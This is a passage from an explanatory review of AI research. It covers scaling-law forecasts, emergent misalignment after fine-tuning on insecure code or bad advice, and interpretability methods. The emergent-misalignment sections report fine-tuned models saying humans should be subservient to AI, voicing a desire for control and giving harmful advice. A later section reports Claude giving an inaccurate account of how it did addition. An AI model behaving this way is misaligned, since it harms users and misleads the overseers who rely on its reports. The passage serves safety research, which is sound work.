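Accuracy depends on computation and hints together. In simplified form, the formula is

accuracy = S(b₁ × log C + b₂ × H + b₃)

where H is the amount of help and S is an S-shaped curve between a floor and a ceiling. A hint can therefore stand in for computation at a fixed rate. If b₁ is 1 and b₂ is 4, with logarithms to base 10, then showing a quarter of the solution has the same effect as tenfold more computation. Once researchers know that rate, they can set H to zero and calculate how a larger model will do without help.

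The main test used Delphi, an open series of models with up to 25 billion weights. With a teacher, the team fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10^20 operations and forecast the GSM8K score of one trained with 10^23. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models trained with up to 10^22 operations reduced the shortfall only to 12 points.

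Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. Some of the ordinary forecasts were far off. The ordinary curve based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that a larger model would score nearly 100% on a set of competition maths problems, but it scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

These results are impressive but have important limitations. The method needs worked solutions or a suitable stronger model, which may not exist for an ability at the frontier. The results also depended on averaging over random seeds. With one run at most sizes, the average error on the Delphi models was 10.2 points instead of 3.3. The main comparisons also leave out any benchmark on which every model in a family scored zero, so they provide little evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that fails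 to appear.

### Where the newer studies disagree

The most direct disagreement is over whether task scores can be predicted. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple say a simple formula predicts them well. Lourie and his 2026 coauthors repeat the earlier 39% finding and advise researchers to compare designs by loss rather than by task score. Both could be right about the tasks they studied. Krajewski and colleagues used 12 popular benchmarks and dropped runs close to chance, while many of the 46 tasks in the earlier study had no such screening.

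Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss. This assumption is probably good enough for choosing between two designs. It is less safe for forecasting a particular score, because a small error in loss can become a large error in accuracy, as the Apple comparison suggests. It also fails for some small models that differ only in their random seed.

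On GSM8K, the Apple team's error was 5.6 points for models with up to 6.7 times more computation, whereas the ordinary Delphi forecast missed by 12 points with ten times more. One likely reason is that a tenth of the Apple models' training data was mathematical reasoning, so even fairly small ones could solve some problems, while most of the Delphi models scored 2% or less. Van Adrichem and colleagues also used an S-shaped curve as their ordinary forecast, so their result doesn't show that the Apple formula would have failed.

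The charge of unpredictability now looks weak for abilities that small models already have in part. It is also weaker than it was in 2022 for abilities on which small models score at chance, but that evidence comes from a few benchmarks that people already knew how to solve. OpenAI's coding forecast has an advantage over later ones because the company registered it before the result existed. The later studies mostly test their formulas on held-back models, which is reasonable but leaves more room to adjust a method after seeing the answers.

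### The record at the frontier

The evidence on the most advanced models is mixed, but by one measure their progress has been fairly steady. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In a September 2026 analysis, it found that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the rate since April 2024 at about 15 points a year.

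Progress on a single test can look very different. ARC-AGI-3, which is unrelated to the science questions in ARC Challenge, puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules. Humans can solve all the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the best score by a frontier model at 0.50% when the test was released in March. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September, the latter using its standard software for comparing models.

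The change looks steadier if we take the logarithm of the odds of success, which is close to what an S-shaped forecast does. The three scores become −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5, a rise of roughly one unit a month over both intervals. But this pattern was visible only afterwards, and three scores could line up by chance. In March, forecasters had almost nothing to extrapolate from, because the best score was 0.50%.

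These models differ in more than scale, because they come from different developers who used different data and training methods. The software around a model can also change its score a great deal. On the same day that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A scaling law fitted to one training recipe has no term for these differences, so neither the leap on ARC-AGI-3 nor the steady rise of Epoch's index tests such laws.

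A developer that has built a series of smaller models in the same way may be able to forecast the next model's scores quite well. People outside the company usually have only the scores of finished models. In March 2026, they could have used the trend in Epoch's index to estimate roughly how much better the best model would be overall by September, but not to predict that it would solve most of a test on which the best models had so far scored almost zero.

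## Training on insecure code and its effects elsewhere in the model

A company that fine-tunes a model for one job will usually test it on that job. Such tests could miss serious side effects if a change in one place spreads, as the second claim of the soup critique holds. The best-known evidence that a change can spread comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws in 2025. The model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called "emergent misalignment". A model is misaligned if it behaves in ways its developers don't want, for instance by encouraging users to hurt themselves. Li, Dai and colleagues say in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that the team discovered the effect by accident.

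### Flawed code and harmful answers

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with vulnerable code. In one example that Li and colleagues reproduce, the code should fetch a page only if the page belongs to a particular company. It checks the address against a pattern in which a dot matches any character, not just a full stop, so it accepts both the legitimate "alerts.mycompany" and "evil-mycompany", a name that an attacker could register.

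*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a later version of the study, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. It reports the effect in several models, and Nature Asia lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct among them. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code over 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers said humans should be subservient to AI. The main test has only eight questions, so 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

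Two control experiments help explain the result. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the effect didn't appear in models trained on secure code or on insecure code that served an educational purpose. The educational control is more revealing because its code was also flawed, so flawed code alone can't be enough to produce the effect. The difference seems to lie in what the code implies about its author. A flawed program written for a security lesson implies that its author is being helpful, unlike the same flaw slipped into a stranger's software.

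### Stronger in some models than in others

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and none of the matching sets of correct answers did. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Insecure code had a weaker effect than any of the bad advice. When the team mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared with 25% bad health advice but required 75% insecure code.

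Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training rewards the ones that score well. OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned in several subjects when it was rewarded for wrong answers. A score carries far less information than a set of written examples, so the model can't simply have copied a malicious style from its training data. They suggest that it drew on a general representation it already had.

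The effect of insecure code is much weaker in some other models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models of 4 to 70 billion weights on 13 datasets. After training on insecure code, the models' average rate of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions was 0.00.

That zero doesn't mean that nothing changed. Domingues and colleagues also tested eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 items, leaving out any that resembled the training data. They measured each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

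change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives users on 60% of items before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, the change is the 0.2 increase divided by the largest possible increase, 0.4, which gives 0.5. By this measure, fine-tuning on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18, an increase that didn't show up in the answers to the eight questions.

Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. For Qwen3.8, the fine-tuning method left an important part of 48 of the 64 layers untouched, which may explain why the model changed so little. The team trained each combination of model and dataset with only one random seed, so some of the differences could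 be due to chance.

The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote datasets so that the same content appeared either as advice or as code. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. This may be one reason insecure code is a relatively weak trigger, since most of the test questions look like ordinary conversation.

### A harmful persona that many answers share

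The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a persona as a type of person that a model can act like. During its original training, a model reads text by and about many kinds of people, some of them malicious. If it learns to imitate a malicious character, strengthening that character makes the model more likely to write code with hidden security flaws, which lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data. The same character also gives bad advice about money and health.

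To look for such a persona, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of them a direction in that activity. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, selected 1,000 features that had become more active, and tested each one by steering, which changes a layer's activity as the model runs:

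h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers that the layer produces for a token, v is the feature's direction, and α sets how far to push. A negative α pushes the model away from the feature.

The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o toward it produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. The team limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. The feature's activity also gave an early warning, rising when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

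A later study, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), induced the effect in other models by steering their activations. In Qwen3.5-27B, moderate steering caused the most misalignment. Weaker steering left the answers coherent but caused little misalignment, and much stronger steering left only 4 of 313 answers coherent enough to count. Steering at layers 24 and 25 had almost no effect, so the result depends on where in the network the steering is applied.

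Some less formal evidence comes from OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In this reasoning, models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes wrote about adopting a "bad boy persona". This fits the explanation, although a model's account of its own reasoning isn't always reliable.

Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues found some evidence against this when they repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But developers had still trained the version without refusals to be a helpful assistant, so it may have had some good behaviour to erode.

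### Whether the same direction explains every case

If one shared persona explains the effect, models trained on different bad data should change in similar ways. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained three misaligned versions on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, respectively. For each version, they found the direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones, then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model in that direction.

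Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Picking five heads at random for each version would give an average of about 0.001 heads in common to all three. A fairer comparison picks only from the six layers just before the point of measurement, because those layers contained every top-five head and heads there may have the most direct influence. Even among the 96 heads in those layers, the average would be only about 0.014.

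Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers didn't become less coherent. The fine-tuning changed weights throughout the network, so it is striking that five heads account for so much of the effect in two of the three versions. But the test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

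All three versions learned from advice. Li and colleagues' results suggest that insecure code may work differently. In their Olmo models, the directions for medical and financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

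This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that the toxic persona feature separated all their misaligned models from the aligned ones, including those trained on code. Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues' directions are average differences in activity, and as Haseeb and Tahir point out, such a difference can include the style or content of the answers as well as misalignment. Two directions could then look unrelated even if they share a harmful component. But that wouldn't easily explain why removing one direction made the other model worse.

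Wang and colleagues' results also point to more than a single evil persona. Obviously bad advice activated features for sarcasm in the models trained on it, while subtly bad advice activated one for understatement. Models trained on insecure code had the most distinctive pattern of features and were more likely to mention a desire for control. There is good evidence for a small family of harmful directions, but not for a single direction that works in every model.

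### How easily training reverses it

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice, though unrelated to programming, worked nearly as well, reducing the score to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour remained above their original levels after the retraining.

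However, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Health advice had removed most of the harmful answers but less of the coding habit. The coding habit and its wider effects must therefore be at least partly separate inside the model.

A quick recovery from misalignment can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model then seemed to resist the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Differences in format might also have contributed to the recovery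 in the OpenAI experiment, especially with health advice, which looks nothing like code.

Some remedies may only hide the problem. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and others in which treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when a prompt contained certain cues.

### How far this supports the critics

The insecure-code experiment strongly supports the claim that a change in one part of a model can spread to others. The researchers weren't looking for the effect, and a developer who tested only the model's programming would have missed it. The fine-tuning data contained no bad medical advice or threats to humanity, but the model produced both because they share something with hidden security flaws. Unlike the inherited defects that worried Bommasani and colleagues, this fault spreads between tasks within one model.

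Li and colleagues dispute that the effect is as unpredictable as it first seemed. They collected 822 chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They then measured how far the original model's internal activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. More distant prompts drew less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no such pattern.

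This is useful, but it is not a forecast. The correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result, and both choices make the relationship look stronger. The method also ranks prompts by risk once someone suspects the data is harmful, so it might not have warned anyone in 2025 that training on insecure code was dangerous.

The evidence gives much less support to the idea that the network is a structureless mixture. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave recognisably malicious answers some of the time, and researchers could turn much of that behaviour up or down by moving the model's activity along one direction out of 2.1 million. In a structureless network, we might instead expect new training to damage many abilities at random and produce confused answers.

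The sharing that lets bad behaviour spread is probably also part of the reason a limited amount of training can make a model polite and careful on subjects its developers never covered. A system with a completely separate module for each subject might contain the damage from insecure code better, but its developers might also have to teach good behaviour to every module.

### Whether a change can stay in one part

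One might hope to prevent side effects by letting fine-tuning change only a few weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this by keeping the original grid of weights, W, and adding a much simpler one to it. In the smallest version, known as rank 1, the addition is the product of two lists of numbers, a and b:

W′ = W + baᵀ

A rank-1 addition changes a grid of weights by multiplying two lists of numbers together and adding the result. For a grid with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the lists contain only 10,000 numbers, while the grid contains 25 million weights. Wang and colleagues describe work by Turner and others that caused emergent misalignment with a rank-1 addition to a single grid, and Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect, also with one rank-1 addition. Such a small change can have wide effects because every token passes through the changed grid.

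It matters which part of a model changes and what else depends on that part. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) tested whether removing a few attention heads, rather than training them, could make a model better at a task. They removed each head on its own, selected the ten whose removal helped most, and tried removing all 175 combinations of up to three of those heads. They then tested the best combination on new questions.

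Accuracy rose for all three models, each with about 3 billion weights, on all four tasks, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was for SmolLM3 on arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%. Some heads evidently make the network worse at particular tasks. The experiments don't show how removing heads affected performance on other tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues' mathematical model suggests why there might be a cost. It has two tasks, with inputs U, V and W that are each 1 or −1 at random. In task A, the model sees U and V, and the right answer is bV. In task B, it sees U and W, and the right answer is aU + cW. The input U is therefore useful in B but only a distraction in A. The model has to give U the same weight, w, in both tasks. Once it has learned V and W correctly, its average squared errors are:

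error on A = w²

error on B = (w − a)²

Training on both tasks equally leads to the compromise w = a/2. If a is 2, then w is 1 and the error is 1 on each task. Removing a head that handles only U changes w to 0. This reduces the error on A to 0 but raises the error on B from 1 to 4, so a change confined to one head still harms the other task.

The team proves that, in this model, training from small random weights concentrates each input in one of three heads. V and W each have a two-thirds chance of ending up in a different head from U, so the chance that U has a head to itself is (2/3)² = 4/9. If U shares a head with V or W, removing that head also removes something useful. Real networks are far more complicated, and the team doesn't claim that this mechanism explains its experimental results.

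Some evidence suggests that cleaner separation is possible. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work by Bair and others, who found small sets of heads whose removal badly damaged one ability and left unrelated ones largely intact. But finding where an ability operates doesn't necessarily show where to change it. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that tracing a fact to particular layers didn't identify the best layers to edit.

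Another approach is to restrict what a model learns without restricting which weights can change. Casademunt and colleagues removed chosen directions from a model's activity during fine-tuning, and reported ten times less emergent misalignment with no loss of performance on the intended task. This suggests that developers can keep a narrow skill and prevent much of its spread, provided they know in advance which directions to block. (Other methods confine a skill to chosen weights from the start of training.)

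## Finding separate functions inside a trained model

Developers can confine a change to one part of a model only if the model has separate parts. They don't design such parts into a dense model, but training may produce some. Armstrong and colleagues looked for them among single neurons and found separable neurons for languages but not for academic subjects. This may be because models spread most of what they represent across many neurons, in which case the single neuron would be the wrong unit to look for.

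### Three features in two dimensions

A network often represents a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in a layer's activity. If the activity consists of two numbers, it has room for two directions at right angles, and the network can read each without interference from the other. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which causes the features to interfere with one another.

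Suppose the layer has to store three features, A, B and C, drawn as arrows of length 1 from the centre of a circle, 120 degrees apart. When several features are active, the layer's activity is the sum of their arrows. To read a feature, the network multiplies the layer's activity by that feature's arrow, number by number, and adds the results. For two arrows of length 1, this gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for an arrow with itself and −0.5 for any two of the three.

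| Active features | Reading on A | Reading on B | Reading on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, setting negative readings to zero removes the interference. When two are active, this still identifies the right features, but each reads only 0.5. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the layer looks as if nothing is active.

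This works well if features are rarely active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, 57% do. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a great many arrows almost at right angles, so any two can overlap far less than in this example.

Superposition makes neurons hard to interpret. Suppose the layer's two numbers are the outputs of two neurons, one vertical and one horizontal, with A pointing straight up and B and C pointing down to the left and right. The vertical neuron outputs 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C. The horizontal neuron outputs 0 for A, −0.87 for B and 0.87 for C, so neither neuron stands for a single feature. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes superposition as one suspected reason why neurons in language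 models often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts.

It also complicates the removal test. Switching off the vertical neuron erases A but also cuts the reading on B from 1 to 0.75. Subtracting A's own contribution is cleaner. If A and B are both active, taking away one copy of A's arrow leaves only B, with a reading of 1. But to do this, a researcher has to know which way the arrows point.

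### Recovering features with a sparse dictionary

Researchers can't see the arrows, only the sums. A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions, learned from many examples of a layer's activity, that can rebuild each example from just a few entries:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here x is the layer's activity, each d is a direction, and each a is that feature's strength, which can't be negative and is usually zero. Training balances two goals:

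training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The term x̂ is the rebuilt activity, and λ sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up to have fewer active features.

In the example with three arrows, the sum of A and B points exactly away from C. Strengths can't be negative, so the dictionary can't represent the sum as "minus C", and the exact answer with the lowest total strength is A and B at full strength. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of dictionary that Wang and colleagues used to find GPT-4o's "toxic persona", estimates the strengths in one quick step, much like the readings and threshold above. With these three arrows, it would give A and B a strength of 0.5 each and rebuild the activity at half its true length. Some error is therefore normal even when the dictionary contains the right directions.

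It may also contain more directions than a person would want. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a made-up title containing the word "Digital", three features responded to that word in different cases and contexts. All three promoted the letter D in an acronym. The team grouped such features by hand because it had found no automatic method that was good enough.

An autoencoder describes what a layer represents but not how the model computes with those representations. Besides attention, each transformer layer usually has a block of neurons that processes the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained a dictionary of features to reproduce the output of these neurons. Each feature takes as input the activity entering one block and contributes to the output of that block and all later ones. Replacing the neurons with these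 features gives a "replacement model".

In an 18-layer test model, the replacement with the largest dictionary (10 million features) matched the original's most likely next token on only 50% of prompts. To exclude easy cases, the team tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, they add the missing activity back as "error nodes" and copy the original's attention patterns. The output then matches exactly, although the two models could still compute it differently.

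With attention fixed, the influences on a feature add up. A feature with a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.3 to another feature adds 0.6 to that feature's input. Researchers can trace the largest contributions back from the answer to the words of the prompt.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, using a dictionary of 30 million features. One of the clearest results concerns the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The model does the sum in roughly four steps:

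1. Features on each number record its last digit, its approximate size and the number itself.
2. At the equals sign, "lookup" features respond to combinations. One responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and another to something near 36 plus something near 60.
3. The digit combination activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The size combination activates one for sums near 92, and another path of intermediate precision helps to narrow the range.
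4. Together these features favour 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The lookup step gets around a limit on what a feature can detect in one step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose it has to respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 because both make 5. Its combined input for those two sums equals its combined input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since the same four numbers contribute. If both correct sums pass the threshold, at least one of the wrong ones must too. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, and memorised pairs of digits provide it.

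When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the trace contains no such procedure. The traced computation also looks quite different from the rotations in the small clock-arithmetic network that Nanda and colleagues analysed.

To check the trace, Ameisen and colleagues changed the original model's activity, setting groups of features to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing the last-digit features disrupted the path that produces the 5 but left the path for approximate size mostly intact. Suppressing the size features did the reverse. When the team suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 with high confidence, as if it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit this explanation, because adding 6 to 6 would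 suggest 92.

Some of this agreement is automatic, because the technique holds part of the network at values calculated from the trace, and effects within that part can't contradict the trace. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence, and those changes do support two largely separate paths.

The addition features do well both when researchers inspect them and when they change them. Researchers can plot each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the patterns are easy to recognise. In one test of changing a feature, the model had to supply the year, 1995, in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active here as well, because 1995 is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the model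 predicted 1998.

The removal test is harder to pass because the model uses the same feature for other tasks. The feature was also active when the model processed a table of astronomical measurements, where it had to predict that an observation of about 39 minutes, starting at minute 6, would end at minute 45. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested checking whether a mechanism for addition also serves other problems, and this one does. Removing the feature to stop the model from doing sums could therefore also damage its citations.

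### What the trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model does. The one-quarter figure is their own rough judgement, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour can be separated into understandable parts. The method could fail on a prompt because the model is tangled or because the dictionary missed the relevant features.

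The error nodes stand for computation that nobody has explained. The method also holds attention fixed, so it shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. This can lead to the wrong conclusion. In one experiment, Claude began to answer a disguised harmful request, then refused at the start of the next sentence. Features that mark a new sentence seemed to help trigger the refusal. With attention fixed, switching these features off mostly made Claude refuse more directly. When the researchers let attention respond to the change, Claude kept complying.

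A single trace is also much easier to read than a map of the whole model. When Ameisen and colleagues looked at all the connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest led to features with no obvious relation to it. Millions of features share the same channel between layers, so two that are never active together can still have a large connection that does nothing in practice. This is another case of interference, here between parts of the computation. The researchers got a more sensible list by accounting for how often features were active together, but that correction also changed the ranking a great deal.

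Even a simple prompt can involve several routes to the same answer. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude activates features for Texas, which help produce "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changes the answer to "Sacramento", so the model does use this step, and it can be edited. But the trace also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found many independent clusters of components doing exactly the same job, and models that follow different procedures for slight variations of one task. When a function is duplicated, removing one copy can have little effect, even if that copy is easy to understand.

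### Removing a few attention heads

Another approach starts with an ability and looks for the parts of the model that the ability depends on. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched for such attention heads in six models with between 1 and 14 billion weights. The obvious way is to switch off each head in turn, choose the one whose removal reduces performance most, and repeat. Finding five heads this way in a model with 1,024 takes 5,120 rounds of testing.

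Bair and colleagues switched off many heads at once and worked out which were responsible. Suppose that removing heads 1 and 2 costs 40 points, removing 1 and 3 also costs 40, and removing 3 and 4 costs nothing. If no removal improves the score, head 1 must account for the whole loss. The general version is

y = Φx + ε

where y lists the scores, Φ records which heads were off in each test, x is the effect of each head, and ε is whatever the sum fails to explain. The calculation favours solutions in which most entries of x are zero. When only a few heads matter, 100 tests can be enough.

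The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, after the team removed the top five heads for each ability:

| Model | School maths | Python code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −40.6 | −11.7 | −80.0 | −18.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −40.8 | −10.4 | −36.0 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −22.8 | −6.9 | −73.0 | −32.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | −23.3 | −36.0 | −32.6 | −30.1 |
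| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −60.5 | −34.9 | −61.2 | −27.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | −31.7 | −49.0 | −21.8 | −17.4 |

The average on four general tests fell by only 0.1 to 3.7 points. Removing the heads the team had found using school maths problems also cut the largest Llama model's score on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points, so these heads weren't tied to one dataset. Bair and colleagues conclude that abilities are more localised in larger models, but their results only partly support this. Among the Qwen models, the one with 7 billion weights lost most on maths and the smallest lost most on code.

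This is good evidence of learned modularity on the removal test, with some qualifications. The team also found "universal" heads that many abilities depend on, and left them out of the main results. Removing one such head from the largest Llama model lowered its scores by 81.3 points on maths, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general tests. The model then tended to repeat a sentence on maths problems, and answered every programming question in one test with a function for checking prime numbers. The specialised heads cannot work without shared parts like this one. Keeping the specialised heads but switching off most of the rest gave poor results.

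The four general tests also cover a limited range of abilities, and an average can hide a larger fall on one of them. Armstrong and colleagues' "code" neurons looked separate from other abilities until the team tested maths. The equation also assumes that the effects of removing heads roughly add up, which isn't true when two heads can each do the same job. Removing both then harms performance a lot, even though removing either one alone has no effect.

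Two of the maths heads pass the inspection test reasonably well. Together they account for a 35-point fall in the largest Llama model, and earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The Claude trace does not explain this kind of step. The experiments switched heads off but did not try to alter what the heads do, so they provide little evidence on the change test.

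A part can also turn out to do something other than what its removal suggests. Bair and colleagues looked for the heads responsible for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. In the two smaller Llama models, removing a single head could reduce scores on a test of this knowledge to chance, but MMLU scores fell to chance as well. The team suspects that the head handles a certain format of multiple-choice question. If so, the format must be more specific than multiple choice in general, because three other tests were unaffected, including ARC Challenge, which is also multiple choice. Either way, the drop in score gives little reason to think the knowledge was gone.

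### Neurons that are active together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divided all the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into groups without choosing the abilities in advance. They recorded how active each neuron was on a large set of texts, then sorted the neurons and the texts at the same time, so that each group of neurons was matched with texts on which it was especially active. The procedure maximises

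average activity within the matched groups × how evenly the groups are sized

The groups make sense to a human reader. With ten groups, the model with 3 billion weights had one for programming and one for writing. With 20, programming split into areas such as debugging and software systems, and writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. To test how informative the groups are, the team trained a simple classifier to identify a text's category from the average activity of each group. With 15 groups in the largest model, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 79.1% for groups from K-means, a standard clustering method.

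Despite the title, these results don't show that the modules are decoupled. The procedure puts every neuron in exactly one group, including any that are equally important for maths and programming, and would divide up even a thoroughly mixed network. The researchers also choose the number of groups. Yu and colleagues say that assigning each neuron to one group is a simplification meant to capture the neuron's main function, and that earlier studies found considerable overlap between the sets of neurons behind different functions.

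The groups partly pass the inspection test, since people can give them sensible names. The main experiments don't test changing or removing them. This is a serious gap, because Armstrong and colleagues could also identify a question's subject from a model's activity, but found no set of neurons whose removal damaged performance on that subject alone.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that a network can perform well and still be badly organised inside. They studied small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so researchers can display any neuron's output across the whole picture as an image.

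Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The team trained other networks to reproduce those pictures by gradient descent, the same kind of gradual adjustment that developers use for language models. In the Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth while leaving the rest of the face mostly unchanged. In the trained network that drew the same skull, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts.

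Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it handles pieces of one idea separately, and "entangled" because things that ought to be independent affect each other. They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it limits these models' ability to generalise and learn new things.

The experiment shows that two networks can produce the same output with very different internal organisation, and that ordinary training doesn't necessarily find the tidier one. It is much weaker evidence about language models. Training on a single picture of a skull doesn't reward a network for learning that jaws move, whereas a language model's training text includes addition in tables, citations and homework, so training can reward reusing one mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues also compared the features that were active on the same paragraph in English, French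 and Chinese, and found more overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. If larger models simply became more fractured, we would expect less overlap.

However, Claude's ability to explain addition is somewhat separate from its ability to add. It can recite the school method for adding two numbers but uses a different one to get the answer, so teaching it a better explanation might not improve its addition.

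### Whether the complexity comes from human text

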